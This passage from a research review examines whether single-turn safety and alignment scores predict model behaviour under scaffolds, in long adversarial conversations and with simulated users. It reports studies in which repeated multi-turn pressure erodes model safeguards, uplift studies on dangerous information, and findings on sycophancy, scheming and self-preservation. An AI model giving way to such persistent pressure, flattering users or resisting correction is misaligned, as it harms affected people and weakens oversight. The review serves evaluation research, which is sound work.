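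*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) provides the best evidence on how often this happens. Gringras registered the main hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, then ran six models on four safety benchmarks, with no scaffold and with three common ones, and analysed 60,112 scored answers. In the ReAct scaffold, the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools. In the critic scaffold, a second copy of the model reviews the first answer, which the model may then revise. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results.

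Averaged over models and benchmarks, ReAct and the critic each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points, and map-reduce lowered it by 7.3. The sycophancy benchmark shows how the ranking of individual models changed. It gives the percentage of answers in which a model did not simply agree with the user:

| Model | No scaffold | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 32.2 |
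| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 45.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 41.4 | 37.0 | 30.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 33.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 29.8 |

ReAct and the critic did not change the order of the five models. Map-reduce moved Claude from first to third and left four of the models within four points of each other. The five-model average rose by only 0.4 points, because Claude's loss and Llama's gain nearly cancelled out.

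Some of this disruption may come from a poor fit between map-reduce and multiple-choice questions. The calls that answered the separate parts almost never included the answer options, although the final call did. On two other benchmarks, restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four of five models. Gringras did not try this on the sycophancy benchmark. Gringras asks for an independent replication because Claude Opus 4.6 did much of the work of building the test software.

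Both studies compare different companies' models, so neither shows how often a scaffold would reverse the order of two alignment methods. Copies of one starting model trained with different methods probably respond to a scaffold more alike than Claude and Llama do. However, a training method could raise a model's win rate on bare prompts and make it worse at following a system prompt, and a test without a system prompt would miss this. A reasonable check would be to run the comparison under a few scaffolds, treating them as a sample from a larger set, much as Miller treats prompts.

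The paper goes too far when it treats a lower-level score as an upper bound on what a deployed system can achieve. Claude scored 0.42 for verification support with a plain prompt and 2.00 with a better one. A bare model's score, whether weak or strong, therefore doesn't establish how good a product built on it will be.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that researchers report a profile of the evidence at each level instead of a single score, together with the scaffold and context in which they collected it.

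### What a person and a model can do together

Users are part of the context $C$, but the experiment with 180 transcripts did not measure what anyone could do with the answers. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to measure this directly for harmful tasks. They define harmful capability uplift as the increase in a person's ability to cause harm with a model, compared with what the same person could do with ordinary tools such as web search. Their main measure is

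$$U=\frac{\text{HAI}}{\text{H}}$$

where $\text{HAI}$ is how well people perform with the model and $\text{H}$ is how well they perform without it. A value of 1 means that the model gives no help.

A third condition, in which the model works alone, shows whether people contribute anything beyond passing on its answers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, but that the models often did better alone than with a novice.

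The ratio is easy to read but awkward near its limits. If 30% of people succeed without help, $U$ cannot exceed 3.3 even if everyone succeeds with the model, so it could never reach 5, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of an effect worth worrying about. If nobody succeeds alone, a single success with the model makes $U$ infinite, which they treat as a sign that the system needs the closest scrutiny. In a small study, however, an infinite $U$ may be luck, because the true success rate without help could be as high as 26% even when none of ten people in the control group succeeds. One of the Anthropic studies they review had ten people per condition.

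Researchers also can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they have to use safe substitute tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest rating tasks on features such as the expertise and tools they require, then checking whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. In their worked example, the chance that a substitute is valid is 88%, but they chose the inputs for illustration, and nobody has yet tested the method on real pairs of tasks.

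For a comparison of alignment methods, the proposal is simpler than it looks. One group would work with a copy trained by method A and another with a copy trained by method B. Both ratios have the same denominator, so it cancels:

$$\frac{U_A}{U_B}=\frac{\text{HAI}_A}{\text{HAI}_B}$$

The group without a model is still needed to show whether either copy helps at all. The result could differ sharply from a ranking by refusal rate, because a model that refuses most direct requests may still give a persistent user enough help to finish the task. In Zhang's study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' safeguards.

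Such studies need many participants and can take months. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports that its sample was too small for statistically significant results. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest fitting a regression that predicts uplift from benchmark scores, and running new human studies only as spot checks or when the prediction is worrying. Fixed prompt sets would then also serve as early warnings. But only five of the nine earlier evaluations they list provide uplift ratios, and those five provide nine ratios across several different tasks, which is far too few to fit such a model.

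## Do single-turn scores predict behaviour in long conversations?

Single-turn scores might predict how well a model performs in long conversations. If a model answers 95% of isolated requests safely, about 95% of its replies later in a conversation would also be safe. A company deciding whether to release a model needs this kind of prediction. The scores might instead predict only which method does better in conversation, which is enough for a researcher who wants to know whether DPO works better than PPO.

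If $s_{m,t}$ is the score of method $m$ at turn $t$, it splits into four parts:

$$s_{m,t}=\mu+a_m+b_t+c_{m,t}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all methods and turns, $a_m$ is the general advantage of method $m$, $b_t$ is the change at turn $t$ that all methods share, and $c_{m,t}$ is the change specific to method $m$ at turn $t$. As with scaffolds, the order of the methods can reverse only if their scores change by different amounts. Suppose method A scores 90 on the first turn and method B scores 80. If both lose 30 points by turn 20, A still leads by 60 to 50, so the single-turn test gave the correct order even though both scores fell. If A loses 30 points and B loses only 15, B leads by 65 to 60.

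### How far scores fall

The steepest falls come from Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. They tested three open models on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and the classifier Llama Guard 4 labelled every reply safe or unsafe. In the short conversations, each side wrote two alternative messages at every step, and the researchers scored all the resulting branches up to the model's sixth reply. They repeated this ten times. For the long conversations, they followed 2,500 unbranched paths per model and request up to the 51st reply. They count messages from both sides, so they call these points depth 11 and depth 101. These are the percentages of safe replies:

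| Request | Model | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | GPT-OSS-20B | 90 | 46 | 28 |
| Medical | Llama-3.2-3B | 100 | 43 | 22 |
| Medical | Gemma-4-26B | 85 | 38 | 15 |
| Weapons | GPT-OSS-20B | 100 | 55 | 38 |
| Weapons | Llama-3.2-3B | 100 | 61 | 44 |
| Weapons | Gemma-4-26B | 100 | 52 | 36 |

Between two-thirds and three-quarters of each fall had happened by the sixth reply, so a six-reply test would have detected most of it. The collapses in SPINE also came mainly in the early turns.

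The first-reply figures are imprecise because each is based on only 20 replies. Each branching conversation starts with two replies and was repeated ten times per model and request. Gemma's 85% is therefore 17 out of 20, and even a perfect score would be compatible with a true rate as low as about 86%. This uncertainty is far too small to explain a fall to between 15% and 44%, but it rules out fine comparisons of the models on the first turn.

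Salmani and Lewis point out that two requests can show that such a decline is possible, but not how common it is. They also used only one classifier, and few real users repeat a harmful request for fifty rounds. The figures include replies given after the model had already answered unsafely, so they mix new failures with continuing ones.

As the long conversations went on, Llama Guard labelled more of the simulated user's messages safe, while the model's replies kept getting less safe, so the decline was not simply due to the user becoming more aggressive. Salmani and Lewis take this as a sign that the accumulated history matters, not just the latest message. That is plausible, but once a model has started to help, a user can still ask for more of the same with an innocuous-looking follow-up, and they accept that their experiment does not isolate the cause.

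A shorter test with many more models produced similar results. In *JMedEthicBench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models through 2,345 Japanese conversations, each with three user messages that pressed the model to breach the Japan Medical Association's ethical guidelines. Two judge models scored each reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest). The median score fell from about 9.5 on the first reply to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third.

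This four-point drop overstates the effect of the conversation history, because the first request was deliberately mild and the last was openly harmful. A model might score 5.5 on the last request even if it came first. Liu and colleagues do not report scores for the final requests without the preceding conversation, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the history and how much from the more harmful request.

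Scores also varied widely between models around the median. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed above 9 throughout, and GPT-5 stayed between 8 and 9. Three models trained specially for medicine ended below 4. The two judges often disagreed about individual replies (correlation 0.64) but almost never about which models were safer overall (0.975), so the differences between models are more reliable than the score of any one reply.

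### The same request with and without a history

To measure how conversation history affects a model's reply, researchers need to give the model the same request twice, once alone and once at the end of a conversation. In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) did this with instructions from AlpacaEval. They added related requests before each instruction, for a total of up to eight user messages, and had a version of GPT-4 write the replies to those requests. Each instruction made sense on its own, so the model under test could use the earlier exchanges but didn't need them. It wrote only the last reply.

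In one version of the test, GPT-4.1 compared this reply with the tested model's reply to the instruction alone. A model that does equally well in both settings should win 50% of the comparisons. Nine of the ten models tested won less than half. GPT-5.2 won 47.6%, GPT-5 Chat 40.2% and Olmo 3.1 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, 34.0%. Qwen 3 8B was the exception, with 53.2%.

In the other version, the judge compared each model's last reply with a GPT-4 reply to the instruction alone and corrected for length. These win rates can be compared with ordinary AlpacaEval scores, and the losses look much smaller. GPT-4.1 scored 82.5% at the end of a conversation and 83.4% on the instruction alone, although it won only 42.0% of the comparisons with its own single-prompt replies. The comparisons between a model's own replies did not correct for length, so some of the apparent loss may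 only be because models write shorter replies late in a conversation.

These drops are small compared with those in the adversarial studies, or with the average loss of 39% that Laban and colleagues found when a task arrived in pieces. Graf and colleagues removed two likely causes of failure. The last instruction did not depend on earlier messages, and the earlier replies came from a strong model rather than the one under test. Their result suggests that a longer history still lowers scores somewhat under these conditions, but that most of the drop in other studies comes from pressure, missing information or the model's own earlier mistakes.

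### Why no standard correction would work

Researchers cannot predict a model's score in long conversations by subtracting a fixed amount from its single-turn score, because the drop varies too much between tests and sometimes there is none. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, compared automated tests that added one user message with tests that added two. Which kind exposed more failures depended on the task and the model. In two of the three tasks, even the one-message tests continued an existing conversation, so the comparison is partly between shorter and longer conversations rather than between single-turn and multi-turn tests.

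Conley and Chang (2026) found that 15 commercial models ranked differently in single-turn and multi-turn tests, and that some did better over several turns. Their report, *Proprietary Problems*, comes from Cisco, which sells security products.

A single-turn safety score is therefore a poor estimate of how safely a model behaves in a long conversation, and it can be too high or too low. A model can score better in a conversation than on the single-turn test without contradicting the earlier bound, $F\ge q_1$, if the conversation opens with a different request from the one tested.

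### The order of different companies' models

For general chat quality, the ten models Graf and colleagues tested rank in almost the same order on AlpacaEval and at the end of a conversation, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Only two neighbouring pairs swapped places, GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Nano with Qwen 3 32B, and the models in each pair were within two points of each other on AlpacaEval.

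These models were easy to rank, however, because their AlpacaEval scores ran from 16.3% to 88.5%. The change in score between the two settings ranged from a loss of 7.7 points for Olmo 3.1 32B to a gain of 2.4 for Llama 3.1 8B, with a standard deviation of about 3 points. If two models' changes vary independently by that much, the difference between those changes has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. A lead on AlpacaEval would then have to be around 8 points before anyone could be confident that it would hold in conversation. Some of this variation is sampling noise, so 8 points is probably too strict, but some leads are much smaller, such as CPO's 0.55-point lead over DPO in raw win rate.

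Longer conversations can also make models easier to tell apart. In *One Battle After Another* (2025), a benchmark of instruction following, each conversation continues until the simulated user loses patience. When the researchers raised the user's tolerance from one level to three, conversations became about twice as long and GPT-5's lead over Llama 4 Maverick grew from 5.0 to 11.9 turns. Most of that growth came from the extra length, since doubling every conversation would have raised the lead to about 10. The ranking of clearly different models was stable after as few as 30 conversations, but similar models still changed order depending on the sample.

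Safety tests often have a more basic problem, which is that models tie on the first turn, leaving no ranking to compare with later turns. All three models that Salmani and Lewis tested had a perfect score on the first reply to the weapons request, as did the four commercial models in SPINE on the first turn of its stereotype conversations. On the medical request, Llama started ahead of GPT-OSS and ended behind it, but this is not good evidence of a reversal, because their first-turn scores were close (20 and 18 out of 20) and each model talked to a user played by a copy of itself, so the two did not face the same simulated user.

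### Do good and bad behaviour go together?

A more indirect argument for trusting the order is that alignment may be a fairly general quality. If a model that is honest under pressure also tends to resist manipulation and accept correction, its rank should depend less on which test researchers use. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) provides evidence of this pattern. Petrova and Burden tested 24 models on 904 scenarios, many with several turns, covering 37 behaviours in six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness, corrigibility (accepting human correction) and scheming. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 to 5, and its scores on 50 scenarios correlated at 0.84 with human raters' average scores.

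Models that scored high in one category tended to score high in the others. Correlations between pairs of behaviours were positive in 95.3% of cases, with an average of 0.54. The first principal component accounted for 60.2% of the variation between models, and the second for 7.8%. Ren and colleagues used the same kind of summary for capability. Petrova and Burden compare the first component to the general factor in intelligence tests.

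Self-preservation was the only behaviour that did not fit this general factor, with a loading of −0.113. They conclude that better-aligned models show less self-preserving behaviour. But a high score on their scale means good conduct, so if self-preservation was scored the same way, the negative loading would mean that better-aligned models did slightly worse on it. The loading is too close to zero to give either reading much support.

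This general factor is only weak evidence that single-turn tests can rank alignment methods. Petrova and Burden did not run the same scenarios as single prompts, so they cannot check whether the two formats rank models the same way. All 37 behaviours also share a judge and a format, and Desai and colleagues found that a shared format makes tests agree more than they otherwise would. In the 19 models with a general capability index, the factor correlated with that index at 0.72. Behaviours that correlate across different companies' models may therefore not correlate among copies of one starting model, which differ much less in capability. The study had fewer models than behaviours, so the factor itself needs replication, and Petrova and Burden leave the comparison of training methods to future work.

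### Methods that start from the same model

The tests in *SaFeR-Steer* are closer to what alignment papers do. The researchers compared their new method with its base model over ten turns. They also tested six existing safety-training methods, all applied to the same Qwen2.5-VL models, which accept images as well as text. These six methods train on single prompts and replies. One of them, MMDPO, is a version of DPO for models that accept both images and text. The researchers also tested a copy trained with only the supervised stage of their own method, which already uses whole conversations.

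Every model answered five sets of single prompts and five sets of conversations with up to ten turns. Four of the conversation sets came from existing single-turn benchmarks. The table shows average safety pass rates in per cent:

| Method | 3B, single prompts | 3B, conversations | 7B, single prompts | 7B, conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.3 | 12.6 | 56.2 | 24.7 |
| TIS | 73.2 | 26.9 | 82.5 | 36.7 |
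| SPA-VL | 73.5 | 23.8 | 77.1 | 37.3 |
| MMDPO | 60.0 | 13.1 | 67.9 | 26.5 |
| SafeRLHF-V | 36.2 | 8.6 | 45.3 | 17.7 |
| GRLHF-V | 39.1 | 12.9 | 54.5 | 19.5 |
| SaFeR-VLM | 72.0 | 32.4 | 74.5 | 55.2 |
| Supervised training on conversations | 79.9 | 41.6 | 83.6 | 50.3 |
| SaFeR-Steer | 81.8 | 55.6 | 87.9 | 64.9 |

According to the paper, methods trained on single turns lose over 40% of their safety in conversation. Measured as a share of the original score, the loss is that large in 11 of 12 cases. The exception is SaFeR-VLM with 7 billion parameters, which lost 26%. SaFeR-Steer also lost 26% at that size, and 32% at the smaller size. Training on conversations does not always prevent a large loss, since the smaller model with only supervised training on conversations lost 48%.

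Much of this fall comes from the scoring. A single reply passes if it gets 3, the highest safety score, while a conversation passes if its average over all turns is at least 2.8. A six-turn conversation, which is about the average length, can pass with one reply that scores 2, but one reply that scores 1 makes it fail. If each reply independently has an 82.5% chance of scoring 3, between 32% and 72% of such conversations will pass, depending on how low the other replies score. The larger TIS model's 36.7% is within that range, so its 46-point fall could have happened even if its replies were just as safe in conversation as alone.

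The nine models rank in mostly the same order on single prompts and in conversations. The rank correlation between the two is 0.92 for the smaller models and 0.88 for the larger ones. With nine entries, though, a correlation of 0.88 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98.

The stability comes mainly from the weaker methods. MMDPO is sixth in all four columns and SafeRLHF-V is last in all four. Among the six methods trained on single prompts, the best three are TIS, SPA-VL and SaFeR-VLM, and at both model sizes their order in conversation is the reverse of their order on single prompts. The reversal means little for the smaller models, because the three were within 1.5 points of each other on single prompts. For the larger, 7-billion-parameter models, TIS was the safest of the six on single prompts, 8 points ahead of SaFeR-VLM, but SaFeR-VLM was the safest in conversation,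 18.5 points ahead of TIS.

The scoring rule may also have contributed to this reversal. Near misses, with a score of 2, count as failures on single prompts but count less heavily against a model in a conversation. In the extreme case where all of SaFeR-VLM's flawed replies were near misses and all of TIS's were serious failures, the rule alone would produce pass rates of about 52% and 32% over six turns, close to the 55% and 37% in the table. Scoring every reply by the same rule in both settings would show whether the conversation or the rule changed the order.

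In one pair of tests, a method beat its base model on single prompts but did worse than it in conversations. On single prompts from the BeaverTails set, the larger TIS model passed 85.6% and its base model 55.9%. In conversations built from the same source, TIS passed 29.2% and the base model 36.1%. The scoring rule could again explain some of this reversal.

The researchers also used their own recipe to train two copies of the smaller model, one on single-turn data and the other on multi-turn data. After supervised training, the single-turn copy passed 21.8% of conversations and the multi-turn copy passed 41.6%. Adding reinforcement learning lowered the single-turn copy's score to 17.1% and raised the multi-turn copy's to 55.5%. Whether reinforcement learning helped depended on the data, which is a problem for any study that tries to rank training algorithms in general using single-turn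 preference data. *SaFeR-Steer*'s test conversations were produced by the same process as its training data, which gives its own method an advantage but should not affect the order of the six others.

### What is known about DPO, PPO and SimPO

None of this answers the question for the methods that most alignment papers compare. A short search found no study that compares how models trained with DPO, PPO or SimPO behave in long conversations. Researchers still compare these methods mainly on single prompts, as Yang and colleagues did.

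The nearest substitute is a set of training runs by Graf and colleagues. They started from the supervised version of Olmo 3 7B and trained copies with DPO, with further supervised training, or with added conversations of two to eight user messages. These are the length-controlled win rates against GPT-4:

| Training | AlpacaEval, single prompts | End of a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 23.9 | 10.0 |
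| Baseline + 10,000 conversations | 25.1 | 24.1 |
| DPO on single-turn preferences | 42.8 | 37.4 |
| DPO + 10,000 conversations | 43.8 | 39.1 |
| DPO + 20,000 conversations, partly self-talk | 44.7 | 43.4 |

Self-talk means that language models wrote both sides of the conversation.

DPO beats the supervised baseline by 19 points on single prompts and by 27 in conversation. A single-turn test would therefore have picked the right winner but understated its advantage. This supports the standard protocol, at least when the gap is this large and the quality being measured is general helpfulness.

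Single-turn scores were a worse guide in the runs with added conversations. Adding 10,000 conversations to the supervised training raised the conversation score by 14.1 points but the AlpacaEval score by only 1.2, which is within sampling error. It also lowered accuracy on MMLU from 66.7% to 61.4% and on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 81.3% to 76.7%. A researcher with only these three single-turn tests would probably have concluded that the added conversations made the model worse. Whether the gain in conversation outweighs the losses on MMLU and IFEval depends on what people will use the model for.

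These results cover only one base model and only chat quality. GPT-4 wrote all the earlier replies, so the test would not detect a method that makes a model build on its own mistakes. When Graf and colleagues used a weaker model to write the earlier replies, the scores changed, but the models usually ranked in the same order.

A second piece of evidence covers only two turns. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a form of DPO that teaches a model to rank conflicting instructions by who gave them. On MT-Bench, the average score fell from the first turn to the second by 1.04 points for the original Llama-3.1-Instruct model, 1.45 after supervised training, 1.48 after ordinary DPO and up to 1.78 for the new variants. The paper suggests that DPO teaches a model to stick to its first answer. But supervised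 training alone produced nearly the same drop as ordinary DPO, so this explanation could apply only to the new variants. MT-Bench has 80 questions, so differences of a few tenths of a point may also be noise.

DPO and SimPO may be too close for any test to order them consistently. In *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, DPO beats SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 by raw win rate, 39.5% to 37.7% with Llama-3-8B and 70.4% to 66.1% with Gemma-2-9B. After the length correction, SimPO wins with both models, 44.0% to 41.8% and 73.1% to 66.9%. Because the order depends on how a judge's verdicts on the same replies are adjusted for length, it is unlikely to hold over twenty turns of conversation, where the length of earlier replies also changes what the model reads next.

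For now, a large gap between methods on single prompts is reasonable evidence that the higher-scoring one will also do better in ordinary, cooperative conversations. It is weaker evidence about safety under pressure, because many models get the top score on the first turn, and in the best comparison of training methods, some of the leading methods switch places between the first turn and later ones. A small gap predicts almost nothing in either case.

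### An experiment that would settle the question

The experiment would train one supervised baseline separately with DPO, SimPO, KTO and PPO, using the same preference data and spending equal effort on tuning each method. It would need perhaps five runs of each method and five of the baseline to allow for variation between training runs.

Each model would then receive the same test requests in three positions: alone, as the fifth user message and as the twentieth. The earlier user messages would be identical for every model, as in *SEQUOR*, but each model would write its own replies to them. The request would stay the same across positions, unlike in *JMedEthicBench*, and a model's mistakes could accumulate, which *TURNWISE* prevents. Fixed messages can't respond to a model's replies, so a smaller second part could use an adaptive user, who would have to be the same for every model. The requests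 should include ordinary tasks, harmful requests and harmless ones that look harmful, and should be hard enough that the models don't all score near 100% on the first turn.

The same judge would score every reply by the same rule in all three positions. The change in average score from one position to the next would give the shared effect $b_t$, which is how much the overall level of scores shifts. The ranking of methods depends on $c_{m,t}$, the part of the change that differs between methods. If $c_{m,t}$ varies no more between methods than between training runs of one method, single-turn tests rank these methods as well as longer tests would. If one method's score falls clearly more than another's in all five runs, a comparison on single prompts alone could rank them wrongly.

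The number of requests needed depends on the smallest difference that matters. By Miller's formula, detecting a difference between failure rates of 20% and 30% with 80% probability takes about 290 requests per model, without the benefit of pairing. With 25 models and 300 requests each, testing the twentieth position alone would require 150,000 replies, including those at earlier positions. Detecting a change in the gap between two methods takes more data than detecting the gap itself, so the number of requests needed would be higher, though the five runs per method would help.

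A pilot could use the models already released with SimPO, without training new ones. With only one run per method, it could not show whether the method or chance caused a reversal. But if even DPO and the supervised baseline changed places between the first message and the twentieth, that would be a good reason to run the full experiment.

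## Can simulated users stand in for people?

In many of the long conversations described so far, a language model played the user. It argued that traffic lights weigh cars, revealed a maths problem one fact at a time and kept asking for advice about weapons. If the simulated user doesn't behave like a person, the results may not apply to conversations with people.

### How a simulated conversation runs

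The researcher first writes a scenario, which describes what the user wants, such as a CV for an accounting job. Many tests add a persona, a description of who the user is. A language model playing the user receives this information and writes the first message. The model under test replies, and the simulated user reads the reply before writing again. A stopping rule ends the conversation. For example, in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026), most simulated users could stop only after the fourth turn, and every conversation was cut off after the tenth. Finally, a judge model reads the transcript and decides whether the behaviour in question occurred.

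Petri, an open tool from Anthropic, gives the simulating model more to do. As *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) explains, an evaluator model reads the scenario, writes a system prompt for the model under test, defines its tools, plays the user and makes up the result of every tool call. It can also roll the conversation back and try another approach, which it often does when the model under test refuses or suspects a test. With Bloom, another open tool from Anthropic, the researcher only describes a behaviour, and the tool generates the scenarios, runs the conversations and scores them.

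Rolling back makes failures easier to find, but the failure rate then depends on how attempts are counted. If a model fails in 5% of attempts and the evaluator makes five independent attempts at each scenario, at least one attempt will fail in about 23% of scenarios. Both percentages are correct, so Souly and colleagues report results for the last attempt, any attempt and the average attempt.

They also found that the basic version of Petri often produced suspiciously convenient tools, obviously fake tool results and unrealistic users. Their own version imitates Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated transcripts from this version as less test-like than basic Petri's 74% of the time. This shows that the setting became more convincing to a model, but not that the simulated users wrote as people do. Some of the scenarios had no user at all.

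### ImpactBench

The largest recent test of this kind is ImpactBench, which Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues at MIT and other universities released in 2026. It has 809 metrics drawn from 26 benchmarks. Each metric covers one behaviour, such as recommending professional mental health support, which is classed as good or bad for users.

For each metric, a language model wrote three situations, each with a version for a teenager and one for an adult. A second model expanded these into scenarios with a persona, an open goal, a hidden goal and several anchors, which are points the simulated user must raise at set turns. Between anchors, the simulated user reacts freely. Running six scenarios per metric with ten models produced 48,540 conversations.

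The models showed the good behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the bad ones in 53.1%. The gap between the best and worst models was 38.6 points for avoiding harm and 15.9 points for being helpful. Some failures appeared only gradually. In one conversation, a model first asked for a student's own ideas but later supplied a thesis, an outline and a complete essay.

Such a profile doesn't produce one fixed ranking. In an invented example, model X shows 75% of the good behaviours and avoids 40% of the bad ones, while model Y scores 65% and 60%. Y leads if the two scores count equally, but X leads if showing good behaviours counts three times as much as avoiding bad ones. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* reports that broad groups of models remained stable under different weightings, though some models with adjacent ranks swapped places.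 Rankings also shifted with the user's age, which had a large effect on some metrics. For example, models were 26.7 points less likely to offer teenagers small steps to try by themselves.

Outside experts checked the judge model by giving 297 ratings on 18 of the metrics. The majority of experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of cases. Cohen's kappa adjusts this figure for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

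Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If $p_e$ is 50%, kappa is 0.667, the published value. Both figures fit 15 matches out of 18. If that is how the team counted, the true agreement could be between about 61% and 94%. The experts also often disagreed with each other, with chance-adjusted agreement ranging from 0.121 to 0.538 depending on the metric.

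This check covers only the judge. Experts and the judge could agree on every transcript even if no real teenager would have had any of those conversations. ImpactBench's internal experts rated 81.4% of sampled conversations as realistic, but the published checks include no comparison with real users.

Liu and colleagues point out that reading transcripts one by one may also miss their flaws. A polite message looks natural in any single conversation. It looks suspicious only when we compare rates across many messages and find, for example, that simulated users are polite in half of theirs and people in a sixth.

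### Simulated and real users compared

Three studies from 2026 compared whole groups of conversations. Liu and colleagues extracted the tasks from 1,000 real conversations with chatbots and gave them to seven simulated users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues, in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, used the 165 airline and retail tasks in τ-bench, where a customer asks an AI agent to change a booking or return a product. They compared 451 people playing the customer with 31 simulated users. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, in *Lost in Simulation*, used 18 of the retail tasks and recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

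| Measure | People | Simulated users | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Polite messages | 19.9% | 39.2% | Seshadri and colleagues |
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Messages with a question | 9.8% | 18.8% | Seshadri and colleagues |
| Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Messages that change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | Zhou and colleagues |
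| User's words per conversation | 150 | 418 | Liu and colleagues |
| Variety of vocabulary (index) | 59.0 | 112.4 | Liu and colleagues |

The figures from Zhou and colleagues are for GPT-4o as the simulated user, and those from Liu and colleagues are for GPT-4o-mini with the persona of "a human user". Simulated users also praised the chatbot far more often than people did. When something went wrong, they tended to suggest another way forward, while people were more likely to complain that the agent was being ridiculous. The evidence on complaints is rough because Zhou and colleagues counted certain words and phrases in all messages, not only those that followed a mistake.

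An agent looks better when simulated users are easier to serve than real people. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulated users, in up to 77.8% of tasks. Language models also rated the service more favourably afterwards. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the rating scale.

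But a simulated user can sound wrong and still predict success rates fairly well. To measure this, Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into groups by difficulty and calculated the average gap between the two success rates:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\hat p_{\text{sim}}(b)-\hat p_{\text{human}}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of tasks in group $b$, $N$ is the total number of tasks, and the two $\hat p$ terms are the agent's success rates with simulated users and with people. With GPT-4o as the simulated user, the average gap was 9.6 points. Different groups of people who did the same tasks differed by 8.1 points. GPT-4o therefore predicted the agent's success almost as well as another group of people would have, although its communication style scored only 31.5 out of 100 for similarity to people's. GPT-5.1 had a more human style but a larger gap, 17.2 points.

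Seshadri and colleagues report a gap of 15.1 points for participants in the United States. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, and with 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded with simulated users 60% of the time. The first difference is probably exaggerated, because the researchers chose those tasks after the agent had failed them five times in a row. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task would fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so new simulated conversations might also have included some successes.

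That problem can't explain why the agent did better with some people than with others, since they all drew from the same 18 tasks. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real success was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among people aged 55 and over, the two groups' success rates were 19 points apart, though the smaller group had only 22 people. A single simulated user cannot match both groups, and an average over all users would hide how poorly the agent did with one of them.

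The reasons for failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone in 48.9% of the simulated conversations but only 24.5% of those with people. In the conversations with people, the user was usually at fault, having misread instructions or left things out.

Differences between simulated users and people could change which alignment method looks best. Suppose one method teaches a model to ask for missing information and another doesn't. If a simulated user volunteers everything in its first message, the test can't show the first model's advantage, and the model's questions may even look like a waste of time. With people who leave things out, that model could be clearly better.

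### Can researchers make simulated users more realistic?

Training a model on real users' messages seems the obvious remedy. UserLM, an 8-billion-parameter model, was built this way, and Liu and colleagues found it the most realistic of their seven. They compared how often real and simulated users gave each kind of feedback, such as praise, complaints or none at all, using the total variation distance:

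$$\text{TV}=\tfrac12\sum_k|p_k-q_k|$$

Here $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of messages in category $k$ from real and simulated users. The result is the smallest share of messages that would have to change category for the two groups to match. It was 6.7% for UserLM and 45.4% for GPT-4o-mini.

Zhou and colleagues found the opposite. On their overall index of similarity to people, UserLM scored 62.0 out of 100, while the best general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 and people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. UserLM sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. The contradiction may come from the different tasks. UserLM was trained on WildChat, a collection of real chats that Liu and colleagues also used for part of their test set, as they acknowledge. The τ-bench tasks require the user to follow detailed instructions about a booking or an order, which a small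 model trained to imitate chat does badly. A simulated user that works for one kind of conversation may therefore fail at another.

Changing the instructions given to simulated users has had mixed results. A persona written to fit the scenario made GPT-5.2 even wordier, at 2,102 words per conversation instead of 659. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how people had behaved in their study, some of its behavior improved, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues had more success telling simulated users to be less polite, which reduced the gap for some of the groups where it had been large.

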